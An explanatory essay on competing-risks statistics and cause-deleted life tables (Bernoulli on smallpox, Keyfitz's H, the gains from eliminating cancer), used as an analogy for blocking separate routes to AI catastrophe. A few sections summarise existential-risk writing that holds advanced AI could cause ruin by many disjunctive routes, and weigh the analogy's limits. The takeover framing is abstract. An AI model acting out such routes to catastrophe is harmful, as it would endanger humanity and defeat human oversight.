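# Competing risks and cause-deleted life tables as a model for blocking one route to AI catastrophe

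## Competing risks, life tables and the question about AI

Competing risks are possible causes of an event that can happen only once, so after one cause produces the event, nobody can observe when the others would have. Death is the usual example. If someone dies of a heart attack at 70, their death certificate won't show that they would otherwise have died of cancer at 74. One of the oldest problems in the field is to work out how much longer people would live if one cause of death disappeared.

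Eliminating cancer would add about three years to life expectancy, much less than its death toll suggests. Cancer caused 21% of all deaths in 2023 in the member states of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, where life expectancy averaged about 81 years. If the gain were proportional to cancer's share of deaths, it would be about sixteen years. For babies born in South Korea in 2024, the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reported a 19.5% chance of eventually dying of cancer, and a gain of 3.3 years if cancer were eliminated.

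Keyfitz (1977), in *What Difference Would It Make if Cancer Were Eradicated?*, named this puzzle the Taeuber paradox, after Conrad Taeuber, who had drawn attention to it. One argument is that cancer then accounted for nearly 18% of American deaths, so a cure should cut deaths by that much. The other is that everyone dies of something, so a cure would only give people "the opportunity to die of heart disease". Keyfitz thought the first argument was sound for the period just after a cure but badly misleading for the long run. The second went too far, since the end of tuberculosis as a major killer lengthened life appreciably. The gain from eliminating one cause of death depends on how long the people saved from it live before another kills them.

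*On the Mathematics of Competing Risks* (Birnbaum, 1979) traces the problem to Daniel Bernoulli, who asked in the 1760s how survival tables would change if inoculation ended deaths from smallpox. The tables combined deaths from every cause, and nobody could say how long a person who had died of smallpox would otherwise have lived. Bernoulli therefore assumed that each year one in eight of the people who had not yet had smallpox caught it, and that one in eight of those who caught it died. He also assumed that people spared from smallpox would die of other causes at the same rate as everyone else their age. Of 1,300 newborns, 622 reached the age of 16 in the original table and about 700 in the table without smallpox. Under these assumptions, eliminating smallpox could not raise the number of survivors at any age by more than a seventh.

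Demographers still use much the same method. A life table shows how many of an imaginary group of newborns are still alive at each age. A cause-deleted life table is the same table recalculated with the death rate from one cause set to zero and all other death rates unchanged.

### Hazards and survival

In a simple example, 10,000 people can die only of cancer or heart disease. Among those still alive, the death rate is 0.01 a year from cancer and 0.04 a year from heart disease. Both rates stay constant with age, which keeps the arithmetic short, although real death rates change a great deal as people grow older.

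Each of these rates is a hazard, the rate at which an event happens at a given time among those who have not yet had it. Demographers call this the "force of mortality". *Competing risks and the clinical community*, a paper on how medical researchers handle such data, similarly describes hazards as momentary forces that pull a person out of the starting state and towards one outcome or the other.

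The hazards of the two diseases add together. Every death in the example has one cause, so the day's deaths are the cancer deaths plus the heart deaths, and both hazards are rates among the same living people. The hazard of dying from any cause is therefore 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 a year. Adding the hazards requires no assumption about how the two diseases are related.

The survival probability is the chance that no fatal event has happened by a given age or date. One cannot get it by simply subtracting 5% of the original group each year, because the pool shrinks as people die. In the first year 488 people die, slightly fewer than 500, and after ten years 3,935 have died, well short of 5,000. The general rule, for a hazard $h(u)$ that may vary with time, is

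$$S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t h(u)\,du\right).$$

The probability of surviving the whole period is the exponential of minus the total hazard over that period. In the example, the hazard adds up to 0.5 over ten years, and $\exp(-0.5)$ is about 0.6065, so about 6,065 of the 10,000 people are still alive.

Since the two hazards add inside the exponential, the survival probability splits into a product:

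$$\exp(-0.5) = \exp(-0.1) \times \exp(-0.4), \quad \text{or} \quad 0.607 = 0.905 \times 0.670.$$

If deaths from cancer and heart disease are independent, 0.905 is the chance of surviving ten years with cancer as the only danger, and 0.670 is the same chance for heart disease. Independence is a further assumption, discussed below, that does not follow from the algebra.

Life expectancy is the average length of life if the death rates of one period applied throughout life. It is calculated by adding up the survival probabilities over all ages, which gives the area under the survival curve. With a constant hazard, this area is one divided by the hazard, so life expectancy in the example is 1/0.05, or 20 years. Using the death rates of one period is a practical compromise. A table for a real generation has to follow its members from birth until none is left, and Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026)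 note in *United States Life Tables, 2024* that the data for this are usually missing or incomplete. A life expectancy of 81 years therefore summarizes the death rates of one year. It does not predict how long babies born that year will live, since death rates may change during their lives.

### Latent times and independence

Statisticians often suppose that each person has a latent time for every cause of death, meaning the time at which that cause would have killed them if no other had done so first. This lets them describe what would have happened to a particular cancer patient without the cancer. If one of the 10,000 has a latent time of 12 years for cancer and 15 years for heart disease, that person dies of cancer in year 12, and the time for heart disease is never recorded. Without cancer, the person would have lived three years longer.

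*Understanding competing risks*, a paper on simulating competing-risks data, reports three objections to latent times. Nobody can observe them, so they remain hypothetical. The data do not in general reveal how a person's latent times are related to each other. And some statisticians doubt that the idea helps with the medical questions that prompted the research. Researchers who simulate competing risks still mostly use latent times, drawing one for each cause and keeping the earliest. Latent times are also hard to avoid when thinking about the removal of a cause, because the gain to each rescued person is the gap between the first latent time and the next.

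Two causes are independent if knowing a person's latent time for one gives no information about their latent time for the other. If the causes in the example are independent, 90.5% of people have a latent time for cancer of more than ten years. Among those people, 67.0% also have a latent time for heart disease of more than ten years, the same share as in the whole group. Multiplying the two shares gives the 60.7% who survive the decade. So under independence, the survival probabilities for the separate causes multiply, and each is the share of the whole group whose latent time for that cause exceeds ten years.

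The assumption that causes of death are independent can easily be wrong. Keyfitz expected people saved from cancer to be more prone than average to heart disease and other illnesses. If so, they would gain less than calculated. Published estimates of the gains from removing a cause of death nevertheless depend on this assumption.

### Crude and net probability

"The probability of dying of cancer" can mean two things. The crude probability is the chance of dying from a given cause while all causes operate. The net probability is the chance of dying from that cause if it were the only one operating. Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018) illustrate the difference in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* with men who have prostate cancer and may die of heart disease first. The crude risk of death from prostate cancer is the risk when deaths from heart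 disease still occur. The net risk is hypothetical because it assumes those deaths have been eliminated.

For the 10,000 people in the example, assuming independence, the position after ten years is this:

| | Both causes operate | Only heart disease operates | Only cancer operates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive | 6,065 | 6,703 | 9,048 |
| Dead of cancer | 787 | 0 | 952 |
| Dead of heart disease | 3,148 | 3,297 | 0 |

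The crude probability of dying of cancer within ten years is 7.9% and the net probability is 9.5%. The net figure is higher because heart disease kills some people who would otherwise have died of cancer within the decade. The crude probabilities add up to the total (787 + 3,148 = 3,935 deaths), but the net probabilities add up to more than the total (952 + 3,297 = 4,249). The excess is 314 because 314 people have both latent times within the decade and are counted twice.

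In the table, removing cancer spares 787 people a death from cancer over the decade, but only 638 more people are alive at the end of it, because the other 149 have died of heart disease. The crude probability of dying from a cause therefore overstates the number of lives that removing the cause will have saved by a fixed date, and the net probability overstates it further.

The two measures differ greatly over a whole lifetime. In the example, a fifth of people eventually die of cancer, so the crude lifetime probability is 20%. The net lifetime probability is 100%, because with a constant hazard and no other causes of death, everyone would eventually die of cancer. Official statistics on the lifetime chance of dying of a disease normally give the crude probability. For example, Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare calculates from 2024 death rates that 25.6% of newborn boys and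 19.1% of newborn girls will die of cancer.

A crude probability also depends on the hazards of all the causes, as Andersen and colleagues point out, because a person can die of cancer only if nothing else kills them first. If the hazard of heart disease in the example fell from 0.04 to 0.01, the lifetime chance of dying of cancer would rise from 20% to 50%, even though cancer had become no more dangerous at any age.

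In the same example, setting the cancer hazard to zero leaves a total hazard of 0.04 and raises life expectancy from 20 years to 25. Removing a cause of a fifth of deaths therefore raises life expectancy by a quarter. In South Korea, removing a cause with almost the same share of deaths raises it by about 4%, so a cause's share of deaths does not determine how much life expectancy its removal adds. The imaginary group has unchanging death rates, unlike a real population, and the timing of deaths matters a great deal.

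### From causes of death to routes to catastrophe

Some writers on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) make a claim much like the second half of the Taeuber paradox. They hold that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to catastrophe by many separate routes, so closing one leaves most of the danger in place. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, listed many things that need to go right for humanity to survive artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a human's. The list runs from technical problems to the conduct of companies and governments. Soares estimated a more than 90% chance of ruin within the lifetimes of people now living, and also granted that outcomes on the different items are correlated.

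By analogy, humanity takes the place of the person, and a route, meaning a distinct way in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe, takes the place of a cause of death. Blocking a route means reducing its hazard to zero, whatever happens to the others. Work that makes one kind of AI failure impossible would then resemble a cure for cancer. In both settings, the general question is when removing one cause makes a large difference to the outcome and when it makes a small one.

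The model may not fit AI catastrophe. Every person dies, but an AI catastrophe may never happen, so one prevented by blocking one route may not happen later by another. Routes may also overlap or share a cause in ways that make independence a poor assumption. Demographers can check their hazard estimates against millions of recorded deaths, but no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes.

The parts of the comparison are supported in different ways. The arithmetic of removing a cause comes from demography and statistics, where it has a long history and its assumptions are well known. The claim that AI has many separate routes to catastrophe comes from writers on existential risk, who argue for it from their understanding of the technology and the institutions that build it. Applying the arithmetic to these routes is a further step. No one seems to have published a cause-deleted table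 for them, and any hazards entered in one would be illustrative rather than measured.

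## How a cause-deleted life table works and why removing cancer adds few years

Daniel Bernoulli calculated in 1760 that eliminating smallpox would add a little over three years to life expectancy at birth. Eliminating cancer in a rich country today would add about the same, even though cancer causes about one in five deaths and smallpox caused only about one in thirteen in Bernoulli's time. The gains are similar because smallpox mostly killed young children, who had decades of life to lose, while cancer mostly kills old people.

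### Bernoulli's calculation for smallpox

Bernoulli wanted to promote inoculation, which meant deliberately infecting people with material from a smallpox sore. This usually caused a mild illness followed by lifelong immunity. Colleagues read his memoir to the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris in the spring of 1760, but it was not published in full until 1766 (Dietz and Heesterbeek, 2002, *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited*). An English translation appears in Bernoulli and Blower (2004), *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox*.

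Bernoulli started with a table by the astronomer Edmond Halley, which showed how many people in Breslau survived to each age but not what they died of. He also needed the yearly chance of catching smallpox and the chance of dying of it once infected. He thought the chance of dying would be easy to find if doctors kept registers of patients' ages and deaths, but that the chance of catching it was harder to determine. Lacking firm figures for either, he set both at one in eight.

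He then worked forward a year at a time. Of 1,300 newborns, 1,000 reached their first birthday. Under his assumptions smallpox had killed about 17 of the others, so without it 1,017 would have reached that age. In the second year, other diseases killed 133 of the 1,000. Bernoulli applied the same rate to the larger group, which meant about 135 deaths among the 1,017 and left about 882 alive at the age of two. The children saved from smallpox therefore faced the ordinary risks of every later year, and many of them died young anyway. Continuing in this way gave him the following numbers of survivors:

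| Age | Alive, with smallpox | Alive, without smallpox | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,017 | 17 |
| 5 | 732 | 780 | 48 |
| 10 | 661 | 728 | 67 |
| 15 | 628 | 705 | 77 |
| 20 | 598 | 678 | 80 |
| 25 | 565 | 644 | 79 |

The difference stops growing at about 20. By that age few people could still catch smallpox, and those saved from it as children were dying of other things. Removing smallpox raised life expectancy at birth from 26 years 7 months to 29 years 9 months, or about 12%. The age by which half the newborns had died rose much more, from about 11 to about 24. Bernoulli also put the result in terms that might appeal to a government, estimating that 175,000 people in France reached 16 each year and that 200,000 would without smallpox.

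Dietz and Heesterbeek derived a formula that shows where the three years come from:

$$L = L_u + (1-c)(L_0 - L_u).$$

Here $L$ is life expectancy with smallpox, $L_0$ is life expectancy without it, $L_u$ is the average time that people live without having had the disease, and $c$ is the share of infected people who die of it. Smallpox kills one in eight of those who catch it, so it takes away an eighth of the years after infection and leaves the years before infection unchanged. In Halley's table people lived 26.6 years on average, about 5.1 of them before any infection and 21.5 afterwards. Without smallpox, those 21.5 years would have been 24.6, because 21.5 is seven-eighths of 24.6. Adding the first 5.1 gives 29.7 years, very close to Bernoulli's own answer.

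Inoculation itself killed a few people. Bernoulli assumed that it killed one in 200, which he considered very pessimistic, and found that this would take less than two months off the gain in life expectancy.

### Building the table step by step

Bernoulli's method depended on a model of how people catch an infection and become immune to it. The mathematician Jean d'Alembert, who criticised Bernoulli's memoir soon after its first reading, devised an alternative that also worked for non-infectious diseases. Modern tables don't need a model of infection either, because death certificates record the age and cause of death.

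In *United States Life Tables Eliminating Certain Causes of Death*, Curtin and Armstrong (1988) applied the modern method to American deaths in 1979–81. They began with an ordinary life table, which gives the probability of dying within each age interval for people alive at its start. Most of the intervals were five years long. For each interval, they calculated the share of recorded deaths from a given cause, such as cancer, and used it to work out the probability of surviving the interval if nobody died of that cause.

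The last calculation uses a rule set out by the statistician Chin Long Chiang. If $p$ is the probability of surviving the interval, and $r$ is cancer's share of the deaths in it, then the probability of surviving it without cancer is

$$p^{\,1-r}.$$

Suppose 1,000 people enter an interval and 100 of them die before it ends, 40 of them from cancer. The probability of survival is 0.9, and other causes account for 0.6 of the deaths. Without cancer, the probability of survival becomes $0.9^{0.6}$, or about 0.939, so the risk of death falls from 10% to about 6.1%. This is slightly higher than the 6% we would get by subtracting the cancer deaths, because about one of the 40 people saved from cancer dies of something else before the interval ends.

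The exponent $1-r$ comes from the relation between hazards and survival. The probability $p$ of surviving an interval is the exponential of minus the total hazard over it, so the total hazard is $-\ln p$. If cancer makes up a share $r$ of the hazard throughout the interval, removing it leaves a total hazard of $-(1-r)\ln p$, and the probability of survival becomes $\exp((1-r)\ln p) = p^{1-r}$.

This derivation assumes that cancer's share of the hazard stays the same within the interval, which is roughly true over five years. It also assumes that the remaining hazards do not change when cancer disappears, which is much harder to check.

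To build the new table, Curtin and Armstrong started again with 100,000 newborns and multiplied by the new survival probabilities interval by interval. Some of the results appear below. The fourth column shows the shares that Chiang's rule implies, given the risks with and without cancer.

| Ages | Alive at start, all causes | Risk of death, all causes | Cancer's share of deaths | Risk of death, without cancer | Alive at start, without cancer |
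|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45–50 | 93,599 | 2.2% | 29% | 1.6% | 94,313 |
| 55–60 | 88,348 | 5.2% | 33% | 3.5% | 90,620 |
| 65–70 | 77,107 | 11.5% | 30% | 8.2% | 82,656 |
| 75–80 | 56,799 | 24.0% | 21% | 19.5% | 66,174 |
| 85–90 | 27,960 | 49.4% | 12% | 45.1% | 37,025 |

The last step converts survivors into life expectancy by adding up the years people live in each interval. Anyone who survives a five-year interval contributes five years, while anyone who dies during it contributes only the part they lived. Curtin and Armstrong assumed that this part had the same average length in both tables. Dividing the total by 100,000 gave a life expectancy of 73.88 years with all causes operating and 76.88 years without cancer, a gain of 3.00 years.

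Removing cancer gives the 100,000 newborns about 300,000 more years of life in total, and the figures imply that roughly 70% of those years come after age 70. It makes little difference to the number of people who reach middle age, since nearly everyone already does. About a third more people are alive at 85, but each of them has only a few years left.

### Estimates for different countries and dates

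Other estimates of the gain from eliminating cancer are of similar size. Keyfitz estimated the gain for American men at 1964 death rates. Demo Memo's *What If We Eliminated Cancer?* (2013), a blog post on population statistics, reports the official American figure for 1999–2001. The Taipei Times reported the interior ministry's figure for Taiwan in 2023. For the Chinese city of Quzhou, *Unraveling life expectancy and death spectrum changes of registered residents* (2025) puts the loss from cancer in 2023 at 3.32% of life expectancy, which is about 2.7 years.

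| Population | Death rates from | Years gained without cancer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, men | 1964 | 2.265 | Keyfitz |
| United States | 1979–81 | 3.00 | Curtin and Armstrong |
| United States | 1989–91 | 3.36 | Official US tables |
| United States | 1999–2001 | 3.2 | Demo Memo |
| Taiwan | 2023 | 3.46 | Taipei Times |
| Quzhou, China | 2023 | about 2.7 | *Unraveling life expectancy and death spectrum changes of registered residents* |
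| South Korea | 2024 | 3.3 | Kyunghyang Shinmun |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since Keyfitz's row covers only men and the populations differ in their other causes of death. Even so, the highest figure is only about three and a half years, for Taiwan, where cancer caused almost 26% of deaths.

Heart disease kills more people than cancer in the United States, and eliminating it would add more years to life expectancy. According to *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* (2013), a newborn had a 31% chance of eventually dying of heart disease and a 22% chance of dying of cancer. Eliminating heart disease would have added almost four years. In the official tables for 1989–91, eliminating all major cardiovascular diseases, which include strokes, added 6.73 years, twice the gain for cancer.

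All these figures are hypothetical, but real declines in cancer have also added little to life expectancy. In Spain, the age-adjusted cancer death rate fell by about 30% for both men and women between 1980 and 2024. In *Changes in life expectancy due to trends in cancer mortality rates*, Llorca, Gómez-Acebo and colleagues (2026) split the growth in Spanish life expectancy over that period among different causes of death. They attributed 0.62 of the 9.0 years that men gained, and 0.80 of the 8.1 years that women gained, to changes in cancer mortality. This calculation differs from deleting a cause because it divides up a change that actually happened. Crudely scaling these gains up from a 30% decline to a complete one would give between two and three years.

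### Constant and rising hazards

Two imaginary populations show why the gain is so small. Both have a life expectancy of 80 years, and in both, cancer makes up a fifth of the hazard at every age, so it causes a fifth of all deaths. The populations differ only in how the hazard changes with age.

If the hazard were the same at every age, life expectancy would be one divided by the hazard, as in the earlier example of 10,000 people. Removing a fifth of the hazard would then raise life expectancy by a quarter, from 80 years to 100.

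Now suppose that the hazard $h(x)$ grows exponentially with age $x$:

$$h(x) = a e^{bx}.$$

This is Gompertz's law, named after the nineteenth-century actuary Benjamin Gompertz, and it describes adult death rates fairly well. If $b$ is 0.1, the hazard rises by about 10% with each year of age and doubles about every seven years. Eliminating cancer again multiplies the hazard by 0.8 at every age. But because the hazard rises with age, a person's new hazard is the same as the old hazard of someone slightly younger. If $s$ is the difference in age, then

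$$0.8\,a e^{bx} = a e^{b(x-s)}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\ln(1/0.8)}{b} = \frac{0.223}{0.1} \approx 2.2 \text{ years}.$$

An 80-year-old in the population without cancer therefore has the death rate that people aged 77.8 used to have. The same 2.2-year shift applies at every age, so the survival curve moves 2.2 years to the right and life expectancy rises by almost exactly that amount. The gain is slightly smaller because the curve must still start at birth, but the death rate at birth is so low under this formula that the difference is about a day.

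Cancer causes a fifth of deaths in both populations, but eliminating it adds 20 years to life expectancy when the hazard is constant and only 2.2 years when the hazard rises by 10% with each year of age. The gains differ because people saved from cancer live much longer afterwards if their hazard is constant. Someone saved at 85 can then expect another 100 years once cancer is eliminated, the same as a newborn. If the hazard rises with age, that person already has a high death rate from other causes, and it doubles every seven years.

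The formula for $s$ does not contain $a$, the hazard at birth, so as long as few people die young, the gain is about 2.2 years whether life expectancy starts at 60 or at 90. Even halving the death rate from all causes at every age would shift the curve by only $\ln 2/0.1$, or about seven years.

Real death rates are much closer to those of the second population. In the American tables for 1979–81, the hazard rose by about 9% with each year of age between the late forties and the late eighties. At that rate, removing a fifth of the hazard at every age would add about 2.6 years, compared with the 3.00 years that Curtin and Armstrong calculated for removing cancer.

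Much of the remaining difference comes from the ages at which cancer kills. It caused about a third of deaths between ages 55 and 60 but only 12% between 85 and 90, so its share of deaths was larger among people who had longer to live. Without cancer, Americans aged 65 to 70 would have had the death rate of people about four years younger, while for those aged 85 to 90 the shift would have been only about a year and a half.

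### How soon the rescued die of something else

The same reasoning resolves the Taeuber paradox, in which a cure for cancer seems to cut deaths either by cancer's full share or not at all. Keyfitz imagined saving the 30,000 Americans who would otherwise die of cancer in the next month. If they had the ordinary death rate for their age, about 0.8 per thousand a month, only 24 of them would die of something else that month, so total deaths would fall by almost the full number of cancer deaths. But the people saved would grow older, and each month more people would join them at ages where heart disease is common. Deaths from other causes would rise until the population reached a new balance.

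In a population with a constant number of births, unchanging death rates and no migration, the share of people who die each year is one divided by life expectancy. If people live 70 years on average, one in 70 dies each year. Keyfitz's gain of 2.265 years for American men was about 3% of their life expectancy, so their death rate would eventually be about 3% lower, and most of the initial fall in deaths would disappear.

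A fall of 3% is small, but a cure still makes some difference in the long run. The difference is larger for causes of death that strike the young. Keyfitz pointed out that ending deaths in childbirth had lengthened life even more than ending tuberculosis. A woman who survives childbirth may live another fifty years. Cancer struck Americans only about ten years earlier than heart disease on average, so for many people a cure would mean dying of heart disease about a decade later.

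### The average gain and the gain to those rescued

The gain of three years is an average over everyone, including the four-fifths of people who would have died of something else and gain nothing from eliminating cancer. To find the gain for the rest, Curtin and Armstrong divided the average gain, 3.00 years, by the chance of dying of cancer, 19.6%. Their published result, which uses unrounded numbers, is 15.36 years. Demo Memo reports that the official figure for 1999–2001 was 14.6 years.

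Their results for several causes of death in 1979–81 show how differently the two measures can rank them:

| Cause of death | Chance of eventually dying of it | Average gain for all newborns (years) | Gain for those who would have died of it (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 41.2% | 5.79 | 14.1 |
| Cancer | 19.6% | 3.00 | 15.4 |
| Stroke and related diseases | 9.8% | 0.91 | 9.2 |
| Atherosclerosis (hardened arteries) | 2.0% | 0.12 | 6.1 |
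| Motor vehicle accidents | 1.6% | 0.62 | 38.3 |
| Conditions arising around birth | 0.6% | 0.47 | 74.3 |

Atherosclerosis killed slightly more people than motor vehicle accidents, but eliminating motor vehicle accidents would have added five times as many years to life expectancy. Most people who died of atherosclerosis were very old, whereas many who died in motor vehicle accidents were young. Conditions arising around birth caused fewer than one death in a hundred, yet eliminating them would have added about half as many years as eliminating stroke, which killed fifteen times as many people.

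For smallpox, the same calculation divides Bernoulli's gain of a little over three years by one death in thirteen. The result is about 41 years for each person saved, more than two and a half times the figure for cancer.

Bernoulli expressed the value of inoculation both as extra survivors at each age and as extra years of average life. He expected the number of survivors to "interest many more people", because it attributes the whole benefit to those who are saved, while the average spreads it across the whole generation.

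The 15 years does not measure how much longer someone just diagnosed with cancer would live if doctors could cure the disease, because some people with cancer die of other causes and others live with it for many years. Curtin and Armstrong warned that their tables cannot be used to estimate death rates among people known to have a disease, which requires separate studies of those patients.

### What the calculation leaves out

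In Curtin and Armstrong's calculation, people still develop cancer as often as before, but they return to normal health at the moment it would have killed them. Preventing cancer altogether might add more years of life, because the disease can also hasten deaths from other causes. But the calculation exaggerates the gain if people who die of cancer tend to be less healthy than average in other ways.

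The estimates for major causes of death are less precise than those for minor ones. Curtin and Armstrong considered their figures for tuberculosis and motor vehicle accidents reasonably accurate, but were less confident in those for cancer and heart disease. Their approximations become less accurate as the assumed change in death rates grows. Most of the years gained from eliminating a major disease also come in old age, where data on death rates are weakest.

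Beltrán-Sánchez, Preston and Canudas-Romo (2008), in *An integrated approach to cause-of-death analysis*, warn that a cause-deleted life table is an accounting exercise and not a forecast. It shows how life expectancy would change if, in a given set of death rates, those from one cause were zero and the rest stayed the same. A real cure for cancer would probably change the other rates too. Keyfitz noted that a quick and cheap cure would free a large share of the country's hospital beds and medical staff to treat other illnesses. That might well lower the death rates from those illnesses.

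## How the gain from removing one cause depends on the other causes

The gain from curing one disease depends on how dangerous the others still are. In the American tables for 1979–81, the separate gains in life expectancy from eliminating cancer and heart disease add up to 8.79 years, but eliminating both would have added more. Someone saved from cancer at 75 may die of heart disease at 77, but without heart disease the same person might live to 90.

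### Keyfitz's H

Medicine is much more likely to prevent 1% of breast cancer deaths than all of them. Keyfitz therefore wanted a measure that suits small improvements and adds up across causes. His measure, $H$, is the percentage by which life expectancy rises when death rates fall by 1% at every age.

To derive it, let $S(a)$ be the probability of surviving to age $a$. Multiplying all death rates by $1+\delta$ multiplies the total hazard up to each age by the same factor, so the survival probability becomes $S(a)^{1+\delta}$. When $\delta$ is small, this is close to $S(a) + \delta\,S(a)\ln S(a)$. Adding up over all ages shows that life expectancy changes by a factor of $1-\delta H$, where

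$$H = -\frac{\int S(a)\ln S(a)\,da}{\int S(a)\,da}.$$

A 1% fall in death rates means that $\delta$ is −0.01, so life expectancy rises by $H$ percent.

If the hazard is the same at every age, $H$ is 1, and a 1% fall in death rates lengthens life by 1%. If the number of survivors falls in a straight line with age, $H$ is one half. If everyone dies at exactly 75, $H$ is zero. Keyfitz put $H$ at about 0.2 for American men and 0.15 for American women. This helps to explain why women in countries with low mortality live only about 10% longer than men, even though men's death rates are about 50% higher on average.

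Cutting all death rates by 1% saves one in a hundred of the people who would have died at each age, and those people can expect to live as long as others of their age. Multiplying $H$ by life expectancy therefore gives the average number of years that a person saved from death goes on to live. For American men in 1964, life expectancy was about 67 years and $H$ was 0.207, so this average was about 14 years.

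Each cause of death $i$ has its own part of $H$:

$$H_i = -\frac{\int S(a)\ln S_i(a)\,da}{\int S(a)\,da}.$$

Here $S_i(a)$ is the probability of surviving to age $a$ if cause $i$ were the only danger. If the causes are independent, these probabilities multiply to give $S(a)$. Their logarithms therefore add, and the parts add up exactly to $H$. Keyfitz calculated them for American men in 1930 and 1964:

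| Cause of death | 1930 | 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis of the lungs | 0.019 | 0.001 |
| Other infectious and parasitic diseases | 0.025 | 0.002 |
| Influenza, pneumonia and bronchitis | 0.037 | 0.008 |
| Diarrhoeal diseases | 0.014 | 0.001 |
| Diseases of infancy | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Cancer and other tumours | 0.019 | 0.030 |
| Heart, circulatory and kidney diseases | 0.064 | 0.084 |
| Motor vehicle accidents | 0.012 | 0.013 |
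| All causes, including those not listed | 0.327 | 0.207 |

In 1964, a 1% fall in cancer death rates would have raised men's life expectancy at birth by 0.03%. It would have raised their remaining life expectancy at age 60 by 0.12%, largely because the added time is a bigger share of a shorter remaining life.

Keyfitz suggested using these numbers to allocate money for medical research. If a given sum could eliminate some fraction of the deaths from either of two diseases, the funder should multiply each fraction by that disease's part of $H$ and fund the disease with the larger product. By this rule, preventing 1% of deaths from heart, circulatory and kidney diseases among men in 1964 was worth as much as preventing 2.8% of cancer deaths or 6.5% of motor vehicle deaths.

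### Why complete removals do not add up

Suppose a man would die of cancer at 78, of heart disease at 80 if he escaped cancer, and of something else at 92 if he escaped both. Curing only cancer gives him two more years. Curing only heart disease gives him none, because he still dies of cancer at 78. Curing both gives him fourteen years, twelve more than the sum of the separate gains.

Small reductions in two causes of death add up because they rarely save the same person from both. If doctors prevented a random 1% of cancer deaths and a random 1% of heart deaths, only one in 10,000 men with this history would escape both diseases.

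If cancer and heart disease are independent of each other and of everything else, the excess over the sum of the separate gains is

$$\int S_o(a)\,[1-S_c(a)]\,[1-S_h(a)]\,da,$$

where $S_c$, $S_h$ and $S_o$ are the probabilities of escaping cancer, heart disease and all other causes up to age $a$. The expression counts the years after both diseases would have struck but before anything else would have. It can't be negative, so the gain from removing both causes is never smaller than the sum of the separate gains. The same problem arises within a single disease. As Keyfitz noted, eliminating each kind of cancer separately and adding the results gives a different answer from eliminating all cancers at once.

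Removing a cause can add much more to life expectancy if another cause has already been removed. In the earlier example where the hazard rises by 10% with each year of age, multiplying the hazard by a fraction $f$ at every age adds about $\ln(1/f)/0.1$ years to life expectancy. Suppose two diseases each make up 40% of the hazard at every age. Removing either one leaves 60% of the hazard and adds 5.1 years. Removing both leaves 20% and adds 16.1 years, about six years more than twice the gain from removing one. This is because the second disease makes up two-thirds of the hazard that remains after the first is removed, so removing it adds 11.0 years.

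The pattern is clearer with five causes that each make up a fifth of the hazard at every age:

| Causes removed | Hazard left | Years added by the latest removal | Years added in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 60% | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 40% | 4.1 | 9.2 |
| 4 | 20% | 6.9 | 16.1 |

If five identical causes account for all deaths, removing them one at a time adds more years of life with each removal, and removing the fifth would leave no cause of death. For the same reason, blocking one independent route to AI catastrophe makes blocking another more valuable.

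As deaths from a single disease fall, each further reduction of the same size also adds more to life expectancy. For a disease that makes up 40% of the hazard, preventing 1% of the deaths it causes adds 0.04 years. Multiplying by 100 gives 4.0 years, but eliminating the disease adds 5.1, because people saved from it once can no longer die of it later. For cancer in 1964, Keyfitz found a gain of about 3% of life expectancy both by scaling up the 1% result and by calculating the effect of elimination directly, but he called the agreement a coincidence that did not hold for heart disease.

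### Diminishing returns from medical progress

Keyfitz was describing the order in which medicine had made progress when he wrote that successive medical discoveries bring "diminishing returns in increased life", a remark that otherwise seems to contradict the table of five causes. Much of the early progress was against infections, and people saved from them usually lived a long time before dying of something else. The main remaining causes were concentrated in old age, so people saved from one soon died of another.

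The five causes in the table all kill at the same ages, so the order of removal makes no difference. Real causes kill at different ages, and medicine happened to deal first with many that killed the young. Reducing tuberculosis made a cure for cancer more valuable, because more people lived long enough to get cancer. But someone saved from cancer still gained fewer years than a young adult saved from tuberculosis.

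The figures for 1930 and 1964 show both effects. Men's life expectancy in 1930 was about 58 years, so an $H$ of 0.327 meant that a man saved from death would live about 19 more years on average. By 1964 this had fallen to 14 years. Over the same period, cancer's part of $H$ rose from 0.019 to 0.030.

Some of that rise came from men dying of cancer at higher rates. Murphy and Topel (2006), in *The Value of Health and Longevity*, calculated how much changes in mortality from each cause added to American life expectancy in each decade from 1950. Between 1950 and 1970, changes in cancer mortality lowered men's life expectancy by about 0.4 years and raised women's by about 0.3 years. The cancer part of $H$ for women rose only from 0.029 to 0.031 between 1930 and 1964.

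### Cancer and heart disease in the United States, 1970–2000

Falling cancer mortality helped raise life expectancy in the United States between 1970 and 2000. Yet Beltrán-Sánchez and colleagues found that the gain in life expectancy from eliminating cancer rose over that period, from 2.54 to 3.27 years, while the gain from eliminating heart disease fell from 6.20 to 3.93 years.

To see how this can happen, write the gain from eliminating cancer as

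$$D = \int S_{-c}(a)\,[1-S_c(a)]\,da,$$

where $S_{-c}(a)$ is the probability of escaping every cause except cancer up to age $a$. At each age, the integral counts the people who would be alive if cancer had not killed them. When death rates change slightly, the gain changes by

$$\Delta D = \int \Delta S_{-c}(a)\,[1-S_c(a)]\,da \;-\; \int S_{-c}(a)\,\Delta S_c(a)\,da.$$

The integral with the plus sign measures the effect of changes in other causes. When fewer people die of heart disease, more live long enough to die of cancer, and those saved from cancer live longer afterwards. The integral with the minus sign measures the effect of changes in cancer mortality, and it exactly equals the number of years those changes added to life expectancy. The formula thus connects how much removing a cause would add to life expectancy with how much past changes in that cause have already added, which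 demographers usually calculate separately.

Adding up Murphy and Topel's figures for the three decades from 1970 gives an idea of the sizes involved:

| | Cancer | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from eliminating the cause, 1970 | 2.54 years | 6.20 years |
| Gain from eliminating the cause, 2000 | 3.27 years | 3.93 years |
| Added to men's life expectancy by falling death rates from the cause, 1970–2000 | 0.37 years | 3.19 years |
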